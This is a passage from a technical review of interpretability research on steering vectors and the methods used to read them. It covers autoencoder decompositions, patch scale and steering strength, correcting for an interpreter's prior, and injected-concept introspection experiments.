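The other cause of misleading decompositions is that a steering vector can reduce features as well as increase them. Of the features active on either side of the corrigibility pairs, 51.2% were more active on the negative side. The vector should therefore contain negative amounts of these features, but the autoencoder can't represent negative amounts, so it assigns them zero.

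The missing feature can then reappear as a different one. Feature 14004 was active on the negative examples, so the corrigibility vector points against it. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either side, but its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of feature 14004. Subtracting one unit of feature 14004 therefore looks like adding 0.82 units of feature 3517:

(−1) × (−0.82) = 0.82

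The decomposition reports feature 3517, although the examples that produced the vector hardly involve it.

Given these criticisms, the refusal result has better support than the sycophancy result. Gradient pursuit doesn't use the encoder, so the encoder's bias can't dominate the result, but Mayne and colleagues note that negative components remain a problem. They suggest decomposing the two sets of activations separately and then subtracting the features, so that the autoencoder receives only ordinary activations and the differences can be negative. The 2024 blog post had done something very similar for refusal, and the two largest differences were in the same two features that gradient pursuit had chosen. Two approaches with different weaknesses therefore support the decomposition of the refusal direction. The post includes no such check for sycophancy.

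### Naming the parts by what they do

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, avoid the mismatch by training a small autoencoder on activation differences. They match each activation from a positive example with the most similar one from a negative example and subtract the two. The autoencoder, whose decoder has no bias, learns to build these differences from only 16 directions, which they call basis vectors. It can still use each direction only in positive amounts, but a consistent decrease in a feature can have its own basis vector.

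To label a basis vector, the researchers steer a model with it. A judge model compares steered and unsteered answers to ten general instructions and describes what changed. Another judge then checks whether steering has the described effect on answers to 128 new instructions. The researchers keep vectors that pass this check, relate to the positive examples and don't duplicate one another.

They applied this to a vector that separates answers to medical research questions from answers to general instructions. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, it split into four parts: cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings, and diseases and their complications. To test whether the parts have more consistent effects than the whole, a judge named the main concept that steering added to each of 128 answers, and the researchers measured how similar these concepts were. Higher values mean more consistent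 effects:

| Model and layer | Whole vector | Basis vectors | Randomly chosen differences | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 | 0.209 | 0.396 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 | 0.187 | 0.452 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 | 0.249 | 0.554 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 | 0.389 | 0.325 |

The last two columns are comparisons that went through the same labelling and selection. Some of the improvement comes from the selection alone, since even randomly chosen differences beat the whole vector in three of the four rows. But across these medical vectors and a second set made from unsafe and safe answers, only 13 random differences passed, compared with 36 basis vectors.

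Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for finding the main axes of variation in a set of vectors, did better than the autoencoder in three of the four rows, but it found different parts from the autoencoder's. In Llama, one concerned climate change and another mental health. A larger autoencoder also splits a vector more finely. On the safety data, going from 16 to 128 directions raised the number of accepted parts from 7 to 33. Hiramatsu and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found the one correct decomposition.

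In the safety data, the vector made from unsafe minus safe answers included components that made the model decline requests, contrary to its label. Removing one of these components noticeably changed how both models responded when the researchers steered at the earlier of two layers, but had little effect at the later one.

Unlike a Patchscope reading, these labels describe what a vector does to a model's text, so they can't also independently explain that text. Patching each basis vector into a target prompt would provide a separate check. Minder and colleagues similarly used the same activation difference for both reading and steering.

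Even an accurate label for a steering vector may not describe its effect on every token. Mayne and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that the same vector could strengthen one feature in some activations and weaken an opposing feature in others. For example, a vector for formality might make a neutral sentence formal but only make a slangy one less slangy. If they are right, no one could predict the wedding vector's effect on "party" from a reading of the vector alone, because the effect would also depend on what the model already represents at that word.

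## Why do vector strength, layer and prompt wording change the reading?

The same steered "party" token can produce different readings depending on how strongly the researchers steer, which layers they use and how they word the target prompt. Strength has the most direct effect because it determines how much of the original token remains in the vector.

### How a strong vector hides the token

Suppose the representation h of "party" has length 10, and αv is perpendicular to h and has length 30. By Pythagoras, h + αv has length √(10² + 30²) = 31.6. Its cosine similarity is 30/31.6 = 0.95 with v and 10/31.6 = 0.32 with h.

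| Length of αv | Length of h + αv | Similarity to h | Similarity to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 31.6 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 100.5 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

An interpreter that receives the vector in the third row may describe a wedding without mentioning the party. That wouldn't show that the model now represents the party as a wedding.

The ratio of the two lengths determines the similarities, so α alone is not very informative. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that the length of the residual stream varies considerably with depth and between model families, so the same α can be negligible in one layer or model and overwhelming in another. It therefore sets the strength as a fraction of the length of h, from 0 to 1. Its strongest setting corresponds only to the second row of the table.

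### What normalisation removes

Steering doesn't remove anything from h, which is still part of the sum. It becomes hard to detect because most current models normalise the residual stream before each attention or MLP block reads it. A common form is

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖ ⊙ g

d is the number of entries in the vector x, ‖x‖ is its length, and g rescales each entry by a learned amount. The model divides h by 10 without steering but divides the whole sum by 31.6 with steering, so the next block receives h at about a third of its usual size.

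Blocks therefore respond mainly to a vector's direction. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped either the directions or the lengths of vectors between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping lengths.

Length still matters, because a block reads the normalised vector but adds its output to the original one. An update of length 5 at right angles turns a vector of length 10 by 27 degrees, but turns one of length 31.6 by only 9 degrees. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) makes the same point about ordinary runs, where a layer can overwrite the residual stream only if its output is about as long as the stream. If 25 layers each add an independent update of length 1, the stream has a length of about 5, so the next layer must add a much longer update than earlier layers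 did to have the same influence.

A strong steering vector therefore reduces the "party" token's share of the input to later layers and makes the combined vector harder for those layers to change.

### Steering strength and patch scale

Researchers can also change a vector's length when they patch it. If s is the length they choose, the placeholder receives

patched vector = s · hₛ / ‖hₛ‖

Changing the steering strength α changes the direction of the steered state, while changing the patch scale s changes only its length. If α is so large that the steering vector obscures "party", no value of s can recover it.

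Because of normalisation, s also has almost no effect on what the next block reads at the placeholder. It mainly determines how quickly the interpreter's own updates change the patched vector. These updates soon outweigh the vector when s is small, but the vector may pass through many layers almost unchanged when s is large. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that this is why their interpreters for open models need vectors much longer than ordinary token embeddings. The vector may have to get through the early layers intact to reach layers that can read it, although the team hasn't studied the mechanism carefully.

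In the example, steering also makes the vector at "party" three times as long. If researchers patch h and hₛ at their natural lengths, the readings may differ partly because hₛ is longer. Using the same s for both removes the difference in length.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains interpreters that add a patched vector to the placeholder's own representation instead of replacing it. With this kind of patch, scaling the vector changes the direction of the sum, because the placeholder's representation is still part of it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) calls the multiplier the "steering coefficient", which can be confusing because it acts on the interpreter and not on the source run.

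### Letting a model explain its own features

Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of patch scale in *Self-explaining SAE features*. They took feature directions, mainly from Google's Gemma 2B, and had the model describe them:

1. Multiply a feature direction by a chosen scale.
2. Ask the model for the meaning of the word "X", and start its reply with "The meaning of the word "X" is", followed by an opening quotation mark.
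3. At layer 2, replace the representation of each "X" with the scaled direction.
4. Let the model finish the definition.

Inserting the direction at the input embeddings also worked, but its scale mattered much more than where it was inserted. At low scales, the model gave contradictory explanations for the same feature. At high scales, it gave generic ones, for example that "X" was a word or phrase for some specific thing.

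Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, give an example from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using a feature that responds to code for handling events such as mouse clicks. At scale 1, the untrained model described the feature as a small hill. At scale 2, it described a device that detects and reports an event, and at scale 3, a formal meeting. The researchers then generated texts to match each description, and 0%, 17% and 3% of them, respectively, activated the feature. They picked this example because it was striking, but it shows that a wrong reading can be as fluent as one that is nearly right.

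Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to find a good scale without already knowing the answer. Their first measure, self-similarity, is the cosine similarity between the feature direction and the vector at the last token of the prompt, taken at layer 16. It tests whether information about the feature has reached the position where the model's answer begins. A low peak often indicated a feature that the method couldn't explain. But self-similarity kept rising after the explanations had become generic, so its maximum didn't identify the best scale.

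The second measure is the entropy of the probabilities for the first word of the answer:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

Entropy is low when the model strongly favours a few words. It often had a local minimum at scales between 30 and 50, frequently where the explanation was best, and it rose as the explanations became generic. But its lowest value overall was usually at a smaller scale, and sometimes at zero, where the model received no feature.

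The combined measure is normalised self-similarity minus a weighted, normalised entropy. It ranked the best scale in its top three much more often than either measure did alone.

### How good were the explanations?

The researchers tested the method on half of the features from an autoencoder at layer 6. They generated 32 explanations per feature, at scales from 0 to 200, and left out cases with low peak self-similarity. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then compared the explanations with existing labels, which GPT-3.5 had written based on a few of the texts that activate each feature most.

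The explanations agreed with the labels for about 51% of features when the judge saw all 32 explanations, and for about 54% when it saw only the top three by the combined measure. The poor explanations probably distracted the judge, because if a single match had been enough, removing explanations could hardly have raised the agreement rate. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, since the labels could also be wrong.

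The researchers then examined 100 random features for which the judge had found a disagreement. They did this twice, with a forgiving and a strict standard for the self-explanations:

| Verdict | Forgiving | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-explanation was correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only the existing label was correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both were correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both were correct, but the right self-explanation was not in the top three | 5 | 10 |
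| Both were wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The feature was hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Self-explanation does clearly better than the existing labels if a description of the word's meaning counts as correct, but the two methods are about equal if the explanation has to identify the word. These standards differ on features like the one for "compile", where the existing label named the word and the self-explanation described its broader meaning.

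The human judgements weren't very stable, though. The stricter standard applied to self-explanations, yet the number of features whose existing label was judged correct rose from 44 to 60. Kharlapenko and colleagues call their own judgement a "potentially very inaccurate" stand-in for the truth. They also judged both answers correct in more than a third of the supposed disagreements, so the real agreement is probably higher than 51%.

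Such descriptions can miss what a feature responds to. For a feature that activates on words starting with "Char", the model's explanations included a gift, apparently from "charity", and something pleasant or charming. Each fits one such word, but even together they don't reveal that the feature responds to the letters. Similarly, a reading of a steered "party" could describe a happy occasion without revealing whether the word "party" is still recoverable.

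### Definitions of points that are not words

The generic explanations at high scales had a precedent in *Mapping the semantic void*, a December 2023 blog post in which mwatkins asked GPT-J to define points in its embedding space that don't correspond to any token. The prompt was "A typical definition of '[artificial vector]' is".

One experiment started from the embedding of "hatred" and subtracted growing multiples of its component along a direction that encodes the first letter, H. Some of the resulting definitions were:

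| Multiple subtracted | GPT-J's definition |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | a strong feeling of dislike or hostility |
| 20 and 30 | "a feeling of hatred or hatred of someone or something" |
| 40 | "a person who is not a member of a particular group" |
| 80 | a period during which a person is in love |

Pushing embeddings in random directions caused the same decay, so the later definitions have little to do with the letter H. If someone steered "party" that strongly, a surprising reading might also be due only to the size of the push.

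mwatkins also had GPT-J define random points at increasing distances from the average embedding. Ordinary tokens are at a distance of about 1. GPT-J defined the average itself as "a person who is not a member of a group", and most definitions were about groups up to the distance of real tokens. Farther out, the definitions described animals, plants and small objects, including "a small round hole". They varied most at distances of 5 to 10. Beyond about 500, they were again mostly about members of groups. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* repeated the experiments on fifteen other open models from four families and found many of the same odd definitions.

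GPT-J defined an empty pair of quotation marks as "A person who is a member of a group", even with no artificial vector. So normalisation, which commenters suggested as the cause, can't fully explain the vague definitions. The model may write definitions like this when it has nothing specific to define.

The results also support the point about length. Beyond a distance of 100, moving a point farther away hardly changes its direction from the origin, so the first block receives almost the same normalised vector. The definitions still became more generic, which suggests that the change came from what later layers could still add to the vector.

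### A different question, a different answer

The generic answer depends on the prompt. For vectors very close to the average embedding, about 90% of the definitions were "to be" or "to become" when mwatkins began the prompt with "According to the dictionary". With "According to the Oxford English Dictionary", 95% were "to be" or "to have". Definitions about people and groups no longer appeared, although the vectors came from the same small region.

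For the "Char" feature, Kharlapenko and colleagues asked the model to repeat "X" four times, with the first three repetitions already written. This recovered the activating token to some extent. Failures were also much easier to recognise than false definitions, because the model usually produced a blank or copied the word "repeat" from the prompt. For "party", it would make sense to use a repetition prompt to test whether the word is still recoverable and a descriptive prompt to find out what else the vector contains.

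In a comment on the post, Minh Nguyen describes informal experiments on a few features, without a systematic evaluation. At higher scales, replacing "word" in the question with "concept" or "number" slightly changed the explanations, and the model tended to write about letters, apparently because it was responding to the placeholder "X" itself. When Nguyen shortened the question to little more than the placeholder and replaced "X" with the token for unknown words, the explanations became more consistent, and the model wrote "char" about 80% of the time. However, the definitions it gave included an informal word for an interesting person and a piece of metal or fruit.

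The choice of placeholder probably matters here because insertion at layer 2 allows the same contamination as in the "Paris Hilton" readings. Pepper and colleagues avoid this by replacing the placeholder's input embedding, and they note that the choice of token then makes no difference. But earlier insertion isn't always better. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues got worse results with Qwen3-8B when they replaced the embedding than when they added the vector after the second layer. They suspect that embeddings have a different format from later layers. They did not compare the two methods formally, and they used trained interpreters.

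Even trained interpreters are sensitive to wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rephrasings of a question shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction. Bauer and colleagues found that some interpreters had chance accuracy because they answered "No" to almost everything, but that the gap between their scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases well. That separation also depended less on phrasing than accuracy did, which is another reason to compare likelihoods as well as texts.

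### How probabilities change with steering strength

A steered model may not simply mention weddings more and more as α grows. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) explain why in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They analyse a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly and has no layers after the one being steered. The steering vector is a difference of means. For each token z, they compare how likely it is in the two sets of contexts:

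M(z) = mean log p(z) in positive contexts − mean log p(z) in negative contexts

In this model, adding αv raises the score of z by αM(z), apart from an amount that is the same for every token. The steered probability is therefore

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token becomes more likely as long as its M is above the current average. But steering also raises that average, because it shifts probability towards tokens with a high M. Once the average overtakes a token's own M, the token becomes less likely again.

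Suppose there are only three possible next words: "food" with M = 0, "guests" with M = 1 and "wedding" with M = 2. With invented starting probabilities, the formula gives:

| α | "food" | "guests" | "wedding" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| 2 | 35% | 23% | 42% |
| 3 | 9% | 15% | 76% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3% | 97% |

As α increases, the probability of "guests" first rises, then falls as probability shifts to "wedding". Someone who tested only α = 0 and α = 5 might conclude that the wedding vector makes "guests" less likely. In this model, the log-odds D of "wedding" over "guests" rise by exactly 1 nat for every unit of α. According to the paper's text, concepts that contain none of the most or least favoured tokens return to their unsteered probability, but under its formula that probability goes to zero.

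Taimeskhanov and colleagues also tested eleven real language models. The probabilities of most tokens they tracked rose and then fell as predicted, while a few kept rising. The share of responses that expressed the target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions where the output became mostly punctuation. At small α, the models got worse at predicting ordinary text roughly in proportion to the square of α, so doubling α made the decline about four times as large. At large α, the decline levelled off.

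The levelling off happens because, when αv is much longer than everything else in the residual stream, normalisation leaves little except the direction of v. The output then no longer depends on the prompt. For a vector made from joyful text, likely next tokens at α = 200 included "happiness" and "laughter", whatever the question was.

At a high enough strength, the steered states at "party" and "talking" both point almost exactly along the steering vector v, so an interpreter will describe them the same way. Reading a second word from the same sentence is therefore a useful check. If its reading matches that of "party", the interpreter is probably describing the steering vector and not the token.

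### Sweeping the settings without choosing the answer

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the steering strength α in two steps. Researchers first find how high α can go before the model's output clearly breaks down. Up to that limit, they choose the strength that expresses the concept most without losing more than a set amount of quality. This is sensible for controlling a model, but in a study of what steering does to "party", the second step would be circular because it picks the strength at which the reading is most about weddings.

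The criterion for choosing the patch scale shouldn't favour weddings either. One option is to check whether the interpreter correctly describes unsteered words from other sentences at a given scale. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained interpreters on correct and on randomised descriptions, then chose the scale with the largest difference in how well the interpreters learned the two. The resulting rule of thumb is to use a length that about 75% of ordinary vectors at the source layer don't exceed. This is a reasonable starting point, though an untrained interpreter may need a different value.

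With the patch scale fixed, a sweep for "party" could look like this:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Length of αv, relative to h | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 |
| Source layer | 12, 20, 28 |
| Target prompt | a kind of thing, a repetition, an occasion to celebrate |

That makes 36 steered readings and nine unsteered ones for each sentence. If an irrelevant vector produced a wedding word in 5% of readings, and the readings were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of the 36 contained a wedding word. A matched random vector therefore has to go through the same sweep.

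Picking the best of several settings can change a result a lot. Pepper and colleagues had an untrained model describe vectors for topics from Wikipedia, then checked whether the correct topic was among the 100 closest matches to the description. It was 0.9% of the time with one fixed scale, and 17.2% of the time when they tried six scales and counted the best match for each vector. Some of the increase may come from better scales, but identifying the best match required knowing the topic. Their tests on feature labels used a fairer procedure, in which they picked the best of six descriptions in one round of scoring and reported its score from an independent round.

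For the "party" vector, researchers should fix the settings, or the whole grid, before looking at any steered readings, using criteria that don't depend on the vector's topic. They should then report all 36 steered readings. If "wedding" appears only at layer 20, with the prompt about celebrations and at the highest strength, they should report that it was absent from the other 35.

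## Does the explanation come from the vector or from the interpreter's own expectations?

Fixing the settings in advance prevents researchers from choosing a convenient reading, but the interpreter might have produced much the same text without the vector. The interpreter's prior is what it would produce from the target prompt and its general knowledge alone. A faithful reading depends on information in the patched vector and reports it correctly. When the prior and the vector agree, researchers can't tell from the text which of them it came from. A test therefore needs vectors containing information that the interpreter would be unlikely to produce from its prior.

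### Purple broccoli

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts with colours in *Faithful-Patchscopes*. In their main example, a model processes "Here is a purple broccoli". They patch the vector from "broccoli" into the target prompt "The color of x is green or purple?", and the model answers "green".

To measure how often this happens, they collected 1,146 everyday objects and counted which colours occur with each one most often in a text collection that imitates Llama's training data. They then ran the following test on four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

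1. Ask the model for the object's colour without any context, offering its two most frequent colours, once in each order.
2. If the model picks the most frequent colour both times, put the object in that model's biased set. Put all other objects in the unbiased set.
3. Run the model on a source prompt that gives the object its second most frequent colour.
4. Patch the object's vector into the question about x, again with the options in both orders, and average the results.

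The score is the show rate:

show rate = answers that name the source prompt's colour / all answers

On average, the show rate was 18.84% lower for the biased objects than for the unbiased ones, with drops from 11.84% to 28.47% depending on the model. Because the order of the options was swapped, an interpreter that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. On the biased objects, Qwen3 4B scored close to this, at 48.2%, but Llama 3 8B scored only 23.4%, so something skewed its answers towards the usual colour.

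The size of the fall is harder to interpret because the unbiased set includes any objects for which the model prefers the less frequent colour even without context. The prior alone would produce the correct answer for those objects, so a high show rate on them doesn't prove that the interpreter used the vector.

Word frequencies also explain only part of the bias. In Llama 3.2 1B, the odds of a bias were about nine times as high when the gap between the two colours' frequencies was one standard deviation larger. But the gap distinguished biased from unbiased objects only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.62, where chance is 0.5).

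### Was "purple" in the vector?

Gong and colleagues attribute the misses to the interpreter falling back on familiar associations. But "green" could also come from a vector that contains little information about purple, because attention may not have carried the colour from "purple" to "broccoli" by the chosen layer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes a similar distinction for trained interpreters, between whether a vector contains a concept and whether the interpreter can put it into words.

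The researchers chose one layer per model using two measures, each averaged over the whole dataset. The first, weighted at 80%, was a logit-lens measure of how strongly the source run favoured the unusual colour. The second measured whether changing the vector along a colour direction would affect the interpreter's answer. The chosen layer is therefore sensible for typical objects, but these averages can't establish that the vector for one particular broccoli contained "purple".

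For the logit-lens measure, the source prompt also included a question like "What color is broccoli?" Because the question comes after the first "broccoli", it can't change the vector there, which is the one patched in the main test. If the logit lens was applied at a later position, the two tests used different vectors.

"Green" may also be in the vector. The source model and the interpreter are the same model, so they have the same associations, and the source run may add "green" to the representation of broccoli. The reading would then be incomplete rather than invented, but it would still count as a failure in the show rate.

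A probe could separate these cases. If a classifier trained on vectors from the same layer recovers "purple" from the vector but the interpreter outputs "green", the error comes from the interpreter. The researchers trained a colour probe to help choose the layer, but they don't report using it to separate the wrong answers this way.

### Subtracting the prior

Their remedy, called BALOR, compares the patched run with a run that has no patch. In the second run, the object's name replaces the placeholder: "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" The scores z from this run reflect only the prior, so the patch has changed the score of a word w by

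z_patched(w) − z_unpatched(w)

BALOR adds this change to the patched score again, multiplied by an amplification factor β:

z_patched + β(z_patched − z_unpatched) = (1 + β) z_patched − β z_unpatched

The corrected probability of w is therefore

p(w) = softmax[(1 + β) z_patched − β z_unpatched]

With β = 0, this is an ordinary Patchscope. For two candidates, the difference in log-probability D from the likelihood comparison becomes

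D_corrected = D_patched + β(D_patched − D_unpatched)

Suppose "green" scores 5 without the patch and 4 with it, while "purple" scores 2 without the patch and 3 with it. The patched interpreter is still more likely to output "green". With β = 1, the adjusted scores are 2 × 4 − 5 = 3 for "green" and 2 × 3 − 2 = 4 for "purple". If these are the only two options, the probability of "purple" rises from 27% to 73%.

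For longer answers, BALOR repeats the calculation at every word. The calculation was more stable when both runs continued with the same new word. Otherwise the two texts diverge, and the scores differ for reasons unrelated to the vector.

The researchers tested the correction with the two-option question and with an open prompt, which states the colours of several other objects and ends in "the color of x is". The show rates for biased objects were:

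| Model | Two options | Two options, corrected | Open prompt | Open prompt, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.1% | 49.4% | 5.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.1% | 71.7% | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.4% | 56.4% | 11.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.2% | 73.5% | 18.4% | 68.9% |

Gong and colleagues describe relative gains of up to 33%, but the figures fit percentage points better. With two options, Llama 3 8B's show rate more than doubled, rising by 33 points. Llama 2 7B only reached the level of an interpreter that always picks the first option.

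The open prompt gives better evidence than the two-option prompt that the vectors contained the colour. Any procedure that suppresses "green" leaves only "purple" when there are two options, but it leaves many other colours when the prompt is open. With the open prompt, the corrected readings still named the right colour about half the time or more, so many of the uncorrected misses probably came from the interpreter.

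Telling the interpreter to answer strictly from the given data was much less reliable. It raised Llama 3.2 1B's show rate on colours from 39% to 63%, but lowered Qwen3 4B's from 35% to 2% on a similar test about gender.

### When the subtraction goes too far

The test can't detect overcorrection, because every source prompt gives the object its less frequent colour. A procedure that always answered with that colour, whatever the vector contained, would have a show rate of 100%.

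Overcorrection can happen because a patch may weaken the prior without adding any evidence for the alternative. A vector from "Here is a broccoli" might bring the associations of broccoli to mind less clearly than the written word does, since fewer layers remain to process it. Suppose this vector gives "green" a score of 4 and "purple" a score of 2.2, with the same unpatched scores as before:

| Source prompt | p(purple), β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
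|---|---|---|---|
| "Here is a purple broccoli" | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| "Here is a broccoli" | 14% | 35% | 65% |

With β = 1, the interpreter gets both right, but with β = 2 it describes an ordinary broccoli as purple. When both runs shared their words, every β tested between 0.4 and 4 improved on the uncorrected Patchscope. That test included no ordinary or green broccoli, so it doesn't show that the whole range is safe.

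Another approach judges candidate phrases without using generation probabilities, so a familiar phrase gets no advantage merely from being easy to generate. Gong, Huang and Wang place each candidate in a fixed prompt and take the model's vectors from neutral text that follows it. They then map these vectors and the original vector into a common format and compare their directions.

### The prior in a before-and-after comparison

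For steering, the prior can hide a real change, as in the earlier example where "birthday" remained the most likely word after "x was held to celebrate a", even though the wedding vector raised D, the log-odds of "wedding" against "birthday". Suppose that the unpatched prompt "The party was held to celebrate a" gives D = −1.80. BALOR would then produce:

| Source run | D, β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
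| Unsteered | −1.61 | −1.42 | −1.23 |
| Wedding vector | −0.29 | 1.22 | 2.73 |
| Matched random vector | −1.10 | −0.40 | 0.30 |

With β = 1, the steered reading switches to "wedding" and the others stay at "birthday". With β = 2, even the random vector produces "wedding".

The correction adds nothing to the likelihood comparison itself. The unpatched term is the same before and after steering, so it cancels:

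D_corrected(hₛ) − D_corrected(h) = (1 + β)[D(hₛ) − D(h)]

The effects of the wedding vector and the random vector grow by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. BALOR can make a hidden shift visible in the text, but comparing likelihoods before and after steering already removes the same prior by subtraction.

Subtraction removes the effect of the prior only if the prior shifts D by the same amount in both runs. But the interpreter might rely more on its prior for some vectors than for others. Suppose the prior alone gives D = −3, and neither vector contains anything that favours either word. If the prior has a weight of 0.8 for the unsteered vector and 0.5 for the more unusual steered one, D rises from −2.4 to −1.5. This looks like a shift of 0.9 nats towards "wedding", although steering has only weakened the influence of the prior. Controls with random and unrelated steering vectors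 can reveal this, as long as they disturb the reading about as much as the wedding vector does.

The interpreter's prior can also exaggerate an effect by expanding a slight trace of a wedding into a stock description with a white dress, rings and a first dance. The before-and-after difference doesn't remove these details, because the interpreter adds them only after the vector introduces the wedding concept. The relevancy score can help identify them.

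### More than the input text?

In the broccoli test, the colour was written in the source prompt. Li and colleagues ask whether readings can also convey privileged information, which one can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. Their text-only baseline already suggested that answering the usual factual questions doesn't require it.

They then trained models to reconstruct the source text from layer-15 vectors, to test whether an interpreter could succeed just by recovering that text. The reconstructions were nearly word for word when the models had the vectors of all tokens. With only one vector, the models kept the structure but often changed the details, for example turning "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". In 22 of 24 comparisons, a language model given only these rough reconstructions answered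 the factual questions better than a Patchscope with a single source and target layer.

Bauer and colleagues call this problem text inversion and say it is a major frustration when evaluating trained interpreters. Zhao and colleagues instead make the reconstruction explicit by training one model to turn a vector into text and having a separate model answer questions from that text alone. Readers can then inspect the text on which the answers are based.

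Text inversion is less of a problem for steering because both source runs process the same sentence. An interpreter that only recovered "Everyone was talking about the party" would give the same reading for both. But an interpreter could also read the steered vector as if it came from a sentence about a wedding party, and add details about weddings that it learned in training.

To find out whose knowledge ends up in a reading, Li and colleagues invented people and finetuned a model on their biographies. They took vectors from the text "My name is" followed by a person's name, and had an interpreter complete phrases like "The country of" that person. The dataset has three versions:

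- **Plausible:** Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- **Shuffled:** the same man comes from a country such as France, so his name no longer helps.
- **Fantasy:** names, countries and hobbies are all made up, such as a sport called "Zephyrball".

Patchscopes gave the right country for 17% of the plausible people, 9% of those with shuffled facts and none of the fantasy ones. When the source model had learned the shuffled facts, the interpreter's answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones.

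The researchers also varied which of the two models had trained on a fantasy world. Averaged over six attributes, the accuracy of Patchscopes was:

| Source model trained on the fantasy world | Interpreter trained on it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 35% |
| No | Yes | 37% |

The last row matters most because the interpreter gave facts the source model had never learned, and it did as well as when the source model had trained on them. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since the last two rows use a version of the dataset with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and the researchers again gave credit if any target layer produced the right one.

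Interpreters may still be able to read another model's knowledge, despite the 0% in the first row. A name's vector may only identify the person, and the source model may retrieve facts about them later. In the version with fewer possible answers, a probe recovered the right one only 18 to 38% of the time, so these vectors may have contained little of that knowledge.

*Activation Oracles* addresses the worry about text inversion with a similar test, in which the source text contains only the name and the facts are shuffled. All of its trained interpreters beat the Patchscopes baseline, which suggests that they extracted some information found only in the source model's weights. This is evidence that privileged readings are possible, but not that an untrained Patchscope produces them.

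Li and colleagues also found that Patchscopes results can change between runs. On their six factual tasks, average accuracy with Llama rose from 38% to 49% when they ran the same evaluation sequentially instead of in parallel on separate processors. Before interpreting a difference between the steered and unsteered "party", researchers should patch the same vector several times to see how much its reading varies.

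### Asking the steered model directly

Instead of patching a vector, one could ask the steered model what it notices, but steering may just have made the model more likely to name the concept. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, makes this explanation less likely by telling the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asking whether it detects one and what it is about. There is no obvious reason why a vector for "bread" would make the model answer "yes" before naming the concept.

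Lindsey made vectors for 50 random words. Each vector was the model's activations on "Tell me about" followed by the word, minus the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added a vector while the model read the question and wrote its answer. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials.

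Lindsey also checked whether the vectors merely made the model say "yes" more often, and found that they did not on unrelated questions normally answered "no". Random vectors led to a detection in only 9 of 100 trials, even at four times the strength used for the concepts. But when the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

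Even a successful answer can contain invented details. With a vector made from text in capital letters, the model correctly linked the injection to loudness or shouting. It also said that the thought stood out unnaturally, but Lindsey suspects this detail may have come from the prompt. In another experiment, Lindsey wrote "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated sentence. The model normally called this an accident, but when Lindsey added a "bread" vector to the earlier text, the model accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it.

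Later studies disagree about what the detections mean. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports moderate detection rates with no false positives across many prompts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can notice that something is wrong without reliably identifying the concept, and that their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words. A steered model that names such a word may therefore be guessing. Steering with a matched random vector can show how often the model guesses the same word anyway.

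Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question the detection itself. In Lindsey's design, every injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd. They added trials without any steering in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept. The table gives the share of trials in which three of their models reported an injected thought:

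| Model | Nothing changed | Vector injected | Only the prompt changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

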